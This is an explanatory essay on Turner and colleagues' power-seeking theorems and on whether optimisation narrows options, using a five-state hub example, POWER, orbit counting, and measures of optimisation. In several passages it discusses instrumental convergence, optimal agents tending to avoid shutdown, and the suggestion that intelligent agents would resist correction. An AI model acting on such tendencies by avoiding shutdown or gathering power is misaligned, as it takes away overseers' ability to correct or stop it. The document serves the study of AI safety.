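# Power-seeking theorems and the claim that optimisation narrows options

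## What are the two claims, and why do they seem to conflict?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that always take the best course of action for some goal. They concern environments in which most goals, however different, favour the same early moves, which are those that keep many later options available. The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proves that such environments are common where something can shut the agent down or destroy it.

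Other writing starts from the seemingly opposite observation that pursuing a goal requires choices, and choices rule out alternatives. Someone who takes one job turns down the others, and a sculptor cannot restore marble that has been cut away. On this view, optimisation narrows future options, and some writers conclude that a system that only optimises cannot stay general.

The option-keeping claim is that most goals favour keeping options open, and the narrowing claim is that pursuing a goal closes options. Each seems plausible on its own, but they seem to conflict because the same agent, pursuing the same goal, would apparently have to both keep its options open and close them.

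### Where the claims come from

The option-keeping claim began as an informal argument about artificial agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the argument for self-protection to the example of a chess robot, which cannot play chess while it is off and so has a reason to stay on. Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*.

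According to that thesis, certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's main example is survival. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. He was wary of calling this a "drive", as Omohundro did, because people file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file them.

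Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the first half of the thesis, which he calls "goal realization", does not imply the second, which he calls "goal pursuit". He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. This gap is smaller in the formal setting of Turner and colleagues, because a single reward function covers everything the agent cares about, including any scruples, and they assume that the agent does whatever scores best by it. The remaining question is how many reward functions make the option-keeping move the best one.

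The narrowing claim has no single origin, but one source is a measure of optimisation. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed starting with the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high, by a process's preferences, as the outcome it achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction, so an outcome in the top millionth scores about 20. By this definition, a strong optimiser is one that achieves an outcome within a small set of the possible outcomes. The measure doesn't show whether the same process could have reached a different small set if its goal had been different.

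A more practical version appears in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on AI and the economics of knowledge. Actions differ in their immediate reward and in which futures they leave possible, and an irreversible commitment rules some futures out. An action with a high immediate reward can leave only one narrow path, where an exploratory action with a lower reward would have kept more states reachable. The contrast is between taking an immediate reward and exploring when one's model of the world may be wrong. It is not between optimising and not optimising, since a far-sighted optimiser that expected to need the lost options would count their loss against the action.

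*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) contains the stronger conclusion that open-ended intelligence does not reduce to optimisation within a fixed representational space. A system may keep getting better at predicting and compressing in the language it has and still be unable to construct a new one. Such a system's stock of concepts stays narrow, but that stock is different from the set of states an agent can reach.

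### The vocabulary of decision processes

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of *states*, each a complete description of the world at one moment, and a finite set of *actions*. When the agent takes an action, the world moves to a next state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier states or actions.

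A *reward function* gives each state a number, and stands for the agent's goal. A *policy* is a rule that picks one action for each state. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and earns the total

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R is the reward function and γ (gamma) is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1. If chance plays a part, the total is an average over what might happen. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy earns more. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and it may have several when there are ties.

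A high "discount rate" here means patience, because the rate, γ, is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. In economics the term has the opposite sense, and a high discount rate describes an impatient person who cares little about next year. An agent with γ near 0 looks only one step ahead. At γ = 0.5, a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its full value. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for more than a third.

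A *resting place* is a state in which the agent can stay forever (Turner and colleagues call it a 1-cycle). A *terminal state* is a resting place that the agent cannot leave, such as a robot's permanent shutdown. A robot idling in the middle of a room is in a resting place but not a terminal state, because it could still move.

Turner and colleagues also leave the reward function out of their description of the environment. This lets them hold the environment fixed and ask which action is best under each of many reward functions. They need this separation to give "most goals" a definite meaning.

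### The hub example

A world with five states is enough to show both claims at work. The agent can move as follows:

- from the start, to A or to the hub;
- at the hub, stay, or leave for B or for C;
- in A, B or C, only stay.

A, B and C are terminal states. The agent can stay at the hub or leave it, but it must leave the start immediately and cannot return. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows all five rewards before it moves.

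Suppose one draw gives A a reward of 0.6, the hub 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4. The start's reward makes no difference, because the agent collects it either way. With γ = 0.9, going to A and staying there earns 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + … = 6, counting from the first move. Going through the hub to B and staying there earns 0.2 at the hub and 8.1 at B, or 8.3 in total, so this route is optimal despite the hub's low reward. With γ = 0.1, going to A is optimal, because it earns about 0.67, compared with 0.3 for the route to B.

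The patient agent can reach four resting places from the start (A, the hub, B and C), three from the hub, and one from B.

The pattern holds well beyond this draw. Let γ approach 1, so that only the place where the agent settles matters. Each of the four resting places is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four lie through the hub. Going to the hub is therefore optimal in three quarters of draws, which is the option-keeping claim in miniature. But look at where the agents end up. A quarter of draws send the agent to A, a quarter to B and a quarter to C, while in the last quarter it stays at the hub. So three quarters of draws also put the agent, within two moves, in a state that it can never leave. The same optimal policies, over the same draws, support both claims with the same fraction. (These are statements about random draws, and nobody should read them as forecasts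 of which goals real agents will have.)

The two claims are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The option-keeping claim is about two actions at one moment. Moving to the hub leaves three resting places within reach, while moving to A leaves one. Turner and colleagues explicitly treat power-seeking as relative in this way, so that an action counts as power-seeking when it leads to more power than some alternative does. The narrowing claim is about one agent at two times, with four resting places ahead of it at first and later only one. Even moving to the hub gives up A. An agent can therefore choose the action that leaves more options at every step and still have fewer options after each step.

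That would make the conflict a misunderstanding, but people often hold stronger versions of the claims. If the option-keeping claim is that optimal agents go on keeping their options open, every draw in which B or C has the highest reward is a counterexample. If the narrowing claim is that optimisation always leads to a single option, the draws in which the hub has the highest reward are a problem for it, because the agent stays at the hub forever with B and C still in reach. But the agent will never go to either, so whether B and C still count as options depends on what "option" means.

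### Three things that "options" can mean

"Options" can mean the *states* the agent can still reach. It can also mean the *courses of action* still available, which are the distinct patterns of visits to states that the agent's policies could produce. A third meaning is *average value*, or how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues use all three and base their measure of power, POWER, on the third.

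In the hub example, the three go together. The last column of the table gives the reward per step that a very patient agent can get, averaged over all draws. These values follow because the highest of n uniform random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average.

| Where the agent is | States still ahead or held | Courses of action | Average best reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Hub | 3 | 3 | 3/4 |
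| A, B or C | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The count of courses of action depends on the convention that a policy picks the same action every time the agent is in the same state. This excludes plans such as "wait at the hub for seven steps, then leave for B". An agent that knows its rewards loses nothing by this, because if B is worth leaving for, it is worth leaving for at once. An agent that was still learning B's reward might want to wait.

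Elsewhere the three meanings come apart, and Turner and colleagues give a case. Take two states, and let the agent rest in the first but make it return at once whenever it visits the second. Compare this with another pair in which it can rest in either. From the first state of each pair the agent can reach two states, so by that count the pairs are equal. But the agent has two courses of action in the restrictive pair and three in the free one, and for a very patient agent the average values are 7/12 and 2/3. (One of the three courses, alternating between the two states, is never strictly better than settling in one of them, so a bare count can also flatter a state.)

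None of these quantities measures how well the agent can do on its own goal. In the draw above, a very patient agent can secure 0.9 per step whether it is at the start, at the hub or in B. Every column of the table falls along the way, but the agent loses nothing by the standard of its own goal, because the average includes goals it does not have. Narrowing in this sense is a loss only to someone who might want something else, such as the agent itself after a change of goal.

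### What decides whether the claims conflict

The answers to five questions determine which of the two effects appears in a given case, and small changes to the hub example show why each question matters.

- How patient is the agent? With γ near 0 it compares only the rewards of A and the hub, and the hub's advantage vanishes: each is the better first move in half of all draws.
- How long does it have? If reward stops counting after the first move, the exits from the hub are worth nothing even to an agent that would gladly have waited for them.
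- Why does it value options? An agent that knows its rewards uses the hub as a corridor, unless the hub itself pays best. If it still had something to learn about B and C, it could have a reason to linger, and if it prized having options as such it might never leave.
- What is the world like? Add a way back from B to the hub, and going to B no longer costs the agent its access to C.
- Whose options count? Let A be shutdown, and let a person want to be able to send the agent there. By heading for the hub the agent keeps three resting places for itself and takes away the one that the person cared about. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others in their environment, but they say that they do not yet formally understand when the pursuit of POWER disempowers anyone else.

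## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about keeping options open?

In the hub example, going to the hub was optimal in three quarters of draws. That figure depends on drawing each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution, and nobody chooses goals that way. The theorems of Turner and colleagues drop this assumption and hold for any reward function, but they use a weaker sense of "most", which causes much of the difficulty in understanding them.

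### Visit distributions

A policy affects the agent's total reward only through which states it leads to and when. Turner and colleagues record this in the policy's *visit distribution*, which gives each state a weight. A visit after t steps adds γᵗ to the state's weight (or the expected amount, if chance plays a part). With γ = 0.9, the agent at the start of the hub example has four visit distributions to choose from:

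| Course of action | Start | A | Hub | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the hub and stay | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the hub to B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go through the hub to C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each row sums to 10, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The total discounted reward for a course of action is the sum of each state's weight multiplied by its reward. The table doesn't include the rewards, so it describes what the agent can do whatever the rewards turn out to be.

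Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if it earns strictly more than all the others for at least one reward function and one γ strictly between 0 and 1. All four rows meet this condition. For example, the route to B is the unique best choice if B has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. Alternating for ever between two states doesn't meet it if the agent could settle in either, so a count of non-dominated distributions excludes it.

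The *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes that action when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. For a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards, it is 3/4 for going to the hub and 1/4 for going to A. Ties count for both actions, so if every state is certain to have the same reward, both probabilities are 1.

But if we are certain that A has a reward of 1 and the other states have 0, the optimality probability is 1 for A and 0 for the hub. Turner and colleagues notice the same thing in their own example, where how we should expect optimal policies to behave seems to depend on our prior beliefs about the goal.

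### POWER and its correction terms

POWER starts from the optimal value V*(s, γ), the most that an agent with reward function R can earn from state s, and averages it over a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues take this idea from the dispositional view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

The plain average has two faults. It includes the reward of the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights in a visit distribution sum to 1/(1 − γ). The definition of POWER corrects both:

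POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², …, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1, and dividing by γ removes the one step of discounting that all the remaining rewards share. The result is a weighted average of the reward per step, from the next step onwards.

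At a terminal state, the agent collects the same reward R forever, so its optimal value is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the scaling factor (1 − γ)/γ gives R. With uniform rewards, the POWER of a terminal state is therefore 1/2 at every γ. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it gets the larger of two uniform rewards, so the POWER of its current state is 2/3.

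If the second state sends the agent straight back, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ rises. A patient agent gains less from a state it can occupy only every other step. The hub's POWER is 3/4 at every γ, the same as its average for a very patient agent.

Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads to at least as much POWER on average. Merely staying alive can therefore seek more POWER than dying but less than a third action that keeps more options open.

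An older measure, information-theoretic *empowerment*, is closer to simple counting. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, counting states it cannot tell apart as one. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it does not converge as n grows.

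POWER also gives odd results, because it assumes that the agent plays optimally. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two states in a small example. One leads to two terminal states, both easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of these can each be reached by only one of the 10^(10^10) available actions.

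The second state has more POWER for most distributions, but an agent that has not found the two rare actions can do more from the first. A variant of POWER for such cases uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one. If rewards are uniform and the agent is very patient, the variant's value at this world's starting state is 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 if it can find three of the five terminal states, and 5/6 if it can find all five.

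### Orbits and the copy argument

POWER, like optimality probability, depends on the distribution of reward functions. If A is certain to have the only reward, A has more POWER than the hub. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing each reward function with versions that assign the same rewards to different states.

A reward function's *orbit* is the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its numbers among the states in every possible way. "Most reward functions favour one action over another" means that, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. The same definition works for probability distributions over reward functions, whose orbits come from permuting which state gets which random reward.

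In the hub example, take a very patient agent and any four distinct rewards for A, the hub, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign them, and only the position of the highest reward matters:

| Highest reward at | Assignments | Best first move | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | A | A |
| Hub | 6 | Hub | Hub |
| B | 6 | Hub | B |
| C | 6 | Hub | C |

So 18 assignments favour going to the hub and 6 favour going to A. Including the start's reward doesn't change the proportion, since the 120 assignments of five distinct numbers split 90 to 30. Three quarters favour the hub, as before, but this result no longer depends on random draws. It holds for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and for 1, 2, 3 and 1,000.

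Counting by hand is impractical in a large environment, so the proof uses a swap instead. If a reward function makes going to A strictly better than every route through the hub, then A must have a higher reward than the hub. Swapping those two rewards also swaps what the agent earns by going to A and by staying at the hub, so staying at the hub now earns more. The new reward function therefore strictly favours the hub.

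Repeating the swap restores the original, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function in the orbit that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours the hub, so those favouring A can never outnumber those favouring the hub. This argument holds without B and C, which matter because they allow more reward functions to favour the hub without adding any that favour A.

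The swap works because the futures behind the hub contain a relabelled copy of the futures behind A. In the table of visit distributions, exchanging the labels "A" and "hub" turns the first row into the second. When the smaller set contains many visit distributions, a single relabelling must turn all of them into members of the larger set. It must also be its own inverse, which means it swaps states in pairs and leaves the others unchanged.

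One swap guarantees only half of the orbit. For the very patient agent, the share reaches three quarters because A can also swap with B or with C, and each of the three swaps turns the 6 assignments that favour A into a different 6 that favour the hub. Turner and colleagues suspect that incentives are stronger in more complex environments, but they leave open whether a million such swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, reports later work with lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, in which the proportion of the orbit rises with the amount of power at stake.

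The copy argument also applies to POWER. If the visit distributions available at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every γ. With known rewards, the hub's POWER is the highest of the rewards at the hub, B and C, and A's POWER is just its own reward. The hub therefore has more POWER in 18 of the 24 assignments, at every γ. The number of assignments in which the hub is the better *move* does depend on γ, and falls to 12 as γ approaches 0.

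### Keeping options open: Proposition 6.9

Proposition 6.9 turns the copy argument into a general result about two actions, a and a′, at a state s. Consider the visit distributions of all policies that take a at s, and those of all policies that take a′ there. Suppose the first set contains a copy of the second. Then two conclusions follow at every γ from 0 to 1, each with its own proviso:

- For most bounded distributions of reward functions, a leads to at least as much POWER on average as a′, provided that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′.
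- For most distributions of reward functions, a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′. Here the proviso is that the agent at s can reach the states that lie behind a or a′ only by taking a, a′ or an action with identical effects.

The result becomes strict if the set behind a also includes a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy. The reverse statements are then false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so at least one orbit has a strict majority for a.

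The hub example meets all these conditions, where action a is going to the hub and action a′ is going to A. The agent can't return to the start, no third action leads to any of the same places, and the route to B is an extra non-dominated option. The second proviso matters because a swap that makes action a more attractive could make a third action even more attractive.

The proposition's "at least as many" allows an even split. A reward function that gives 0 to one state and 1 to the other four has an orbit of five members. With γ strictly between 0 and 1, moving to the hub is better if the 0 is at A. Moving to A is better if the 0 is at the hub, because passing through the hub then means a step without reward. The two moves tie in the other three cases, so the proposition holds with only one case favouring each move. If the reward is instead 1 at one state and 0 at the others, the hub is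 better in three cases, A is better in one, and the moves tie in one.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Turner illustrated the proposition with a shopping trip. Before setting out, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate them. If you insult them, you lose the lift but can still do everything else. The futures available after the insult therefore fit inside those available after the polite call, and being polite is better for most goals. Turner called the requirement delicate because one part of the environment must fit exactly into another.

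### Larger sets of final states: Theorem 6.13

Swapping A with B doesn't satisfy Proposition 6.9, because the agent reaches B one step later than it could have reached A, and with γ below 1 that delay changes the total discounted reward. Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem because it applies to agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, and a one-step delay doesn't change that average.

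The theorem replaces visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*, which record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Four are available from the start of the hub example, and in each the agent spends all of its long-run time in one resting place. In other environments, the agent might divide its time among the states of a cycle. A recurrent state distribution is non-dominated if it is the single best one for some reward function.

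Let L and K be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from s. The theorem has two conditions:

- L contains a copy of K.
- The distributions in L and K share no states with any non-dominated recurrent state distribution that is available from s but belongs to neither set.

Then, for most distributions of reward functions, ending up in L is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in K. If L also has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the reverse statement is false. In the hub example, L is settling at the hub, B or C, and K is settling at A. Together they cover every place to settle, so the second condition holds automatically, and the 18-to-6 count is an instance of the theorem.

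Turner and colleagues prove as a corollary that if an agent can settle permanently in at least two states, then for most reward functions, ending up elsewhere is at least as good as settling in any given one of them. With three or more such states, it is not true that for most reward functions, settling in the given one is at least as good as ending up elsewhere.

The agent may still pass through a state where it could stay, provided it can also leave, but it cannot leave a terminal state. An agent with many other places to settle will therefore tend not to enter a given terminal state at all. The theorems' conclusion about shutdown follows from this.

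Their example is the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If the player moves left, a ghost kills them and the game ends in a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most are nothing like the game's own score.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked what happens if every game ends on the same blank screen. Turner accepted that this argument then fails. Agents that maximise average reward would have no particular tendency to live or to die. He attributed this to how the environment is built, and agreed that such agents are a poor model of what to expect in that case.

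Theorem 6.13 is about where agents end up, so it doesn't by itself show which action they take. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. Yet with uniformly distributed rewards and a very patient agent, the first action is optimal only a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time.

Turner's example in the interview shows how this can happen. An agent can teleport to every place on Earth but one, and it can spend a step on an upgrade that adds the last place. The upgrade gives the agent more power, but it only causes a delay if the agent wants to go anywhere else. POWER depends on the mean of what agents can achieve across goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it even when skipping the upgrade is better for most goals.

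If two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions, and one set contains a copy of the other, then the action leading to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The result about keeping options open is therefore most secure in environments where choices rule out later options.

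### Is "most" a probability?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a count over permutations is not a probability. Their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. AI designers usually try to write a good reward function, and they don't permute its rewards at random. Turner and colleagues add that it may still be hard to pick out the members of an orbit that don't reward a harmful kind of power-seeking.

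The theorems apply even when the agent's goal is known exactly, because they cover distributions that put all their probability on one reward function.

This is correct, but it answers only part of the objection. Suppose the known reward function gives A 0.9, the hub 0.2, B 0.6 and C 0.4. The theorem implies that at least half of the function's orbit, the 24 ways of rearranging these rewards, favours the hub. For a very patient agent, 18 of the 24 do. The function itself is one of the other 6, so the agent will certainly go to A. When the goal is known, the theorem describes its rearrangements but does not establish what an agent with that goal will do.

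The count becomes a probability if one's beliefs about rewards treat all states alike, meaning that permuting the states leaves the beliefs unchanged. The orbit of such a distribution contains only the distribution itself, so "at least half of the orbit" must include it, and the hub is at least as likely to be optimal as A. Independent, identically distributed rewards are the standard example. This argument does not apply if one has reason to think that designers favour some states over others.

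Turner goes further in the dissertation's abstract, taking the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would "very probably" resist correction. That step needs a premise about how real goals are spread over their orbits, which the theorems don't supply. He was more guarded in the interview, where he pointed out that goals usually depend on features of the world, and that a permuted version of such a goal may not be expressible using the same features.

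If a robot's reward is the charge in its battery, most permutations of that reward assign its values to states regardless of charge. A designer who can only write rewards in terms of charge could never produce those permutations, even by mistake. The orbit, which is the set of all permutations of the reward, would then contain many goals that the designer could not have specified. Even if most goals in the orbit favoured keeping options open, that would be weak evidence about the goals the designer might specify.

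### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues note that their results cover only finite environments in which the agent sees the full state, and only policies that are exactly optimal. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents would seek power.

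Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later relaxed the assumption of optimality. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the danger from AI. Turner said in the AXRP interview that the 2021 paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk.

The theorems also don't measure how much options are worth. They only concern which action is better, so a reward function that slightly favours the hub counts the same as one that strongly favours it. POWER does measure amounts, but the hub's lead of 3/4 to 1/2 is an average over many goals, and an agent with one goal may gain far more than this average or nothing.

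Within this framework, we can't set a fixed penalty for entering the hub and then count the goals for which entering is still worthwhile. The penalty would be a low reward at the hub, and the permutations move that reward around with the others.

The theorems do not imply that the agent stays where it has many options. The corollary about resting places applies to the hub as much as to A. In 18 of the 24 assignments, the best place to settle is somewhere other than the hub. The same is true of A, B and C individually, so most assignments avoid any given terminal state, but only 6 avoid all three. Statements about "most reward functions" cannot simply be combined across comparisons, because each may hold for a different majority.

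Once the agent has reached the hub, it can settle there, at B or at C. Theorem 6.13 also applies to this choice, with B and C as the larger set. Leaving is optimal under 16 of the 24 assignments, even though it lowers the agent's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2. Neither exit is favoured over the hub individually, but leaving is optimal more often because there are two exits and only one hub. The same counting argument explains why most assignments favour moving to the hub on the first move and why most favour leaving it on the second.

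## In what sense does optimisation narrow options?

In half of all draws in the hub example, a very patient agent gives up options twice. It gives up A by going to the hub, and then gives up the hub and one of its exits by leaving through the other. The agent makes both moves to get the best result for its goal. Whether optimisation is responsible for narrowing its options depends on whether "options" means the set of states the agent can still reach, the range of outcomes its behaviour leads to, or the value it could obtain across many different goals.

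### The reachable set never grows

A state's reachable set contains every state the agent could reach from it in one or more moves. In the hub example, this set has four members for the start, three for the hub and one for B.

Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′. If it can reach a state from s′ in n moves, it could already reach that state from s in n + 1 moves by going to s′ first. The reachable set of s therefore contains the reachable set of s′, so no move can enlarge the set.

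The proof doesn't depend on rewards, so it holds for any policy, whether optimal, terrible or random. It also holds when moves have random outcomes, as long as the set of reachable states includes every state the agent has a nonzero probability of reaching, which is how Turner and colleagues define reachability.

The set shrinks only when the agent makes a move it cannot undo, because if it can get back from s′ to s, it can still reach everything it could reach before. A robot that can always return to where it was in a room loses no options by moving around, however hard it optimises.

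The full set of states that an agent can reach can't grow along a path, even when the agent seems to gain options. A student who qualifies as a doctor can do new things, but they could already reach those things by qualifying first. Qualifying reduces the number of steps left. In the hub example, the agent can reach two states in one move from the start, three from the hub and one from B. Measures that fix the number of steps, such as empowerment, can therefore rise along a path. Discoveries can also look like growth. An agent that finds an unfamiliar door learns of more states that it can reach, but it could have gone through the door before it knew about it.

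*Photons = Tokens* makes a recent and strong version of the narrowing claim, arguing that a firm using AI to optimise aggressively along one strategic path "forecloses alternatives that no subsequent computation can reopen". "Alternatives" here means reachable states, since the argument concerns a set of feasible states that shrinks when the firm makes an irreversible commitment.

In this sense the claim is correct, because an irreversible commitment permanently removes some states from the set the firm can reach. But it does so whether or not the firm was optimising. A firm that signs a twenty-year lease on a whim gives up just as many options as one that signs the same lease after months of calculation. To attribute the loss to optimisation, one would also have to show that optimisers make irreversible commitments more often than other agents do.

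### Options that the agent's own rule excludes

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Intelligence as Trajectory-Dominant Pareto Optimization*, describe a kind of narrowing that comes from how the agent chooses. Their agents have several costs to minimise along a trajectory, a whole sequence of states and actions. One trajectory dominates another if it is no worse on any cost and better on at least one.

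A *Pareto trap* is a set of trajectories that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different trajectory dominates at least one of them. To reach the better trajectory, the agent would have to accept a temporary increase in some cost. An agent that refuses all such increases can keep making small improvements inside the trap without ever leaving it.

The hub example contains a simple version of this, with a single reward in place of several costs. In the earlier draw, A has a reward of 0.6, the hub 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4. An agent that always takes the higher immediate reward goes to A and never reaches B, though it could have gone there through the hub. A very patient optimal agent accepts one step at 0.2 in the hub, then goes to B and collects 0.9 per step forever.

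Truong and Truong conclude that escaping a trap requires giving up local optimality, and that more optimisation within the same region won't help. This is true of agents that compare only neighbouring trajectories. But an agent that compares all the trajectories open to it will prefer the better one if its total costs are lower. The trap results from optimising over too small a set of alternatives, so it is weak evidence that optimisation itself closes options.

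The paper's case is also mainly conceptual. The agent in its illustrative model minimises two quantities, one of which is the loss of access to more complex states, so it already has a reason to keep its options open. The model therefore can't show whether agents with other goals would do the same.

### Hitting a small target

Some definitions of optimisation already include narrowing. On Yudkowsky's measure, an agent's optimisation power depends on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Treat the four resting places in the hub example as equally likely outcomes. An agent that settles in the best one has hit a target of one in four, so its optimisation power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The second best scores 1 bit, the third about 0.4 and the worst 0. (An agent that picks one of the four at random averages about 0.85 bits, so a positive score is not a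 sure sign of optimisation.)

But the 2 bits don't measure how many options the agent has lost. If the hub has the highest reward, the agent stays there and scores 2 bits with B and C still in reach. If B has the highest reward, the agent goes to B and also scores 2 bits, but now it can't reach anything else.

The two kinds of narrowing also happen at different times. Anyone who knows the four rewards, and knows that the agent is optimal and very patient, can predict where it will settle before it moves, while it can still reach all four outcomes. Yudkowsky connects optimisation with prediction in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he says it is useful to describe a system as an optimiser when disturbances make its intermediate steps hard to predict but a narrow final outcome remains predictable.

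The score also depends on what would have happened without the optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the measure using a default probability for each outcome, so a score of 2 bits means the default chance of an outcome at least as good as the actual one was 1/4.

Suppose the default is a random agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and the hub. Whenever it is at the hub, it is equally likely to stay, go to B or go to C. This agent ends up in A half the time, and in B and C a quarter of the time each. The probability that it stays at the hub forever is zero.

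Against this default, an optimal agent scores 1 bit for settling in A when A is best, and 2 bits for settling in B or C when one of those is best. When the hub is best, the agent's score for staying there is infinite, because the default agent has no chance of doing the same. Staying at the hub is now the smallest target, although it leaves the most options open.

A commenter on the post objected that choosing the default is most of the problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the measure reflects this difference only if someone has already built it into the default probabilities.

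The result also depends on which parts of the world one includes. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will decide whether the world is saved and is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it into the good position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, this puts at least one bit of entropy somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat. The switch now has one possible position instead of two, so the world is more orderly in the respects that someone cares about, but the physical world as a whole is not.

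*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* without referring to preferences. Such a system tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at the right answer. A satellite is not an optimising system in this sense, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a nudge.

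For a very patient agent that does best at B, the target set contains only B, and the basin consists of the start, the hub and B. The agent returns to B if someone moves it back to the hub, but not if someone puts it in A, because A is outside the basin.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also fits the definition. The ball has no goal and makes no choices, so this kind of narrowing doesn't require an agent.

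Flint separately considers *retargetability*, which is whether a tiny change to a system could give it a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, while no comparably small change will make the ball roll somewhere else. The robot and the ball may both end up in a very small target set, but the robot could do much more if its goal were different.

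*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) makes a similar point by comparing two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up every move in a table. They play identically, so they hit equally small targets. But if the rules change so that three in a row loses, only the first program still plays well.

If optimisation means steering into a small target set, it narrows outcomes by definition. That doesn't show that the agent has lost access to anything or couldn't pursue another goal.

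### What the agent can still do for other goals

POWER gives a clearer sense in which optimisation can involve a loss. In the hub example, a very patient agent's POWER is the average of the highest reward it can reach. This falls from 4/5 at the start to 3/4 at the hub and 1/2 at B.

These figures are the average of the highest of n independent uniform rewards. The chance that all n are below x is xⁿ, so the average is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). An agent heading to B loses 1/20 of a unit of POWER on the first move and 1/4 on the second.

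The agent can still get as much value for its own goal, because it gives up only places it has no reason to settle in. But it loses the ability to serve goals it doesn't have, such as one under which A or C is best. Shah notes that power concerns the ability to achieve "a wide variety of goals, instead of a particular one".

If the agent is very patient and chance plays no part, POWER can never rise along a path. The set of states the agent can reach can't grow, so the best long-run reward can't rise for any reward function, and neither can its average over reward functions. When chance is involved, an agent can gain POWER through luck, as it might if it gambled between shutdown and a state with many exits, and won. But no action can raise a very patient agent's POWER on average.

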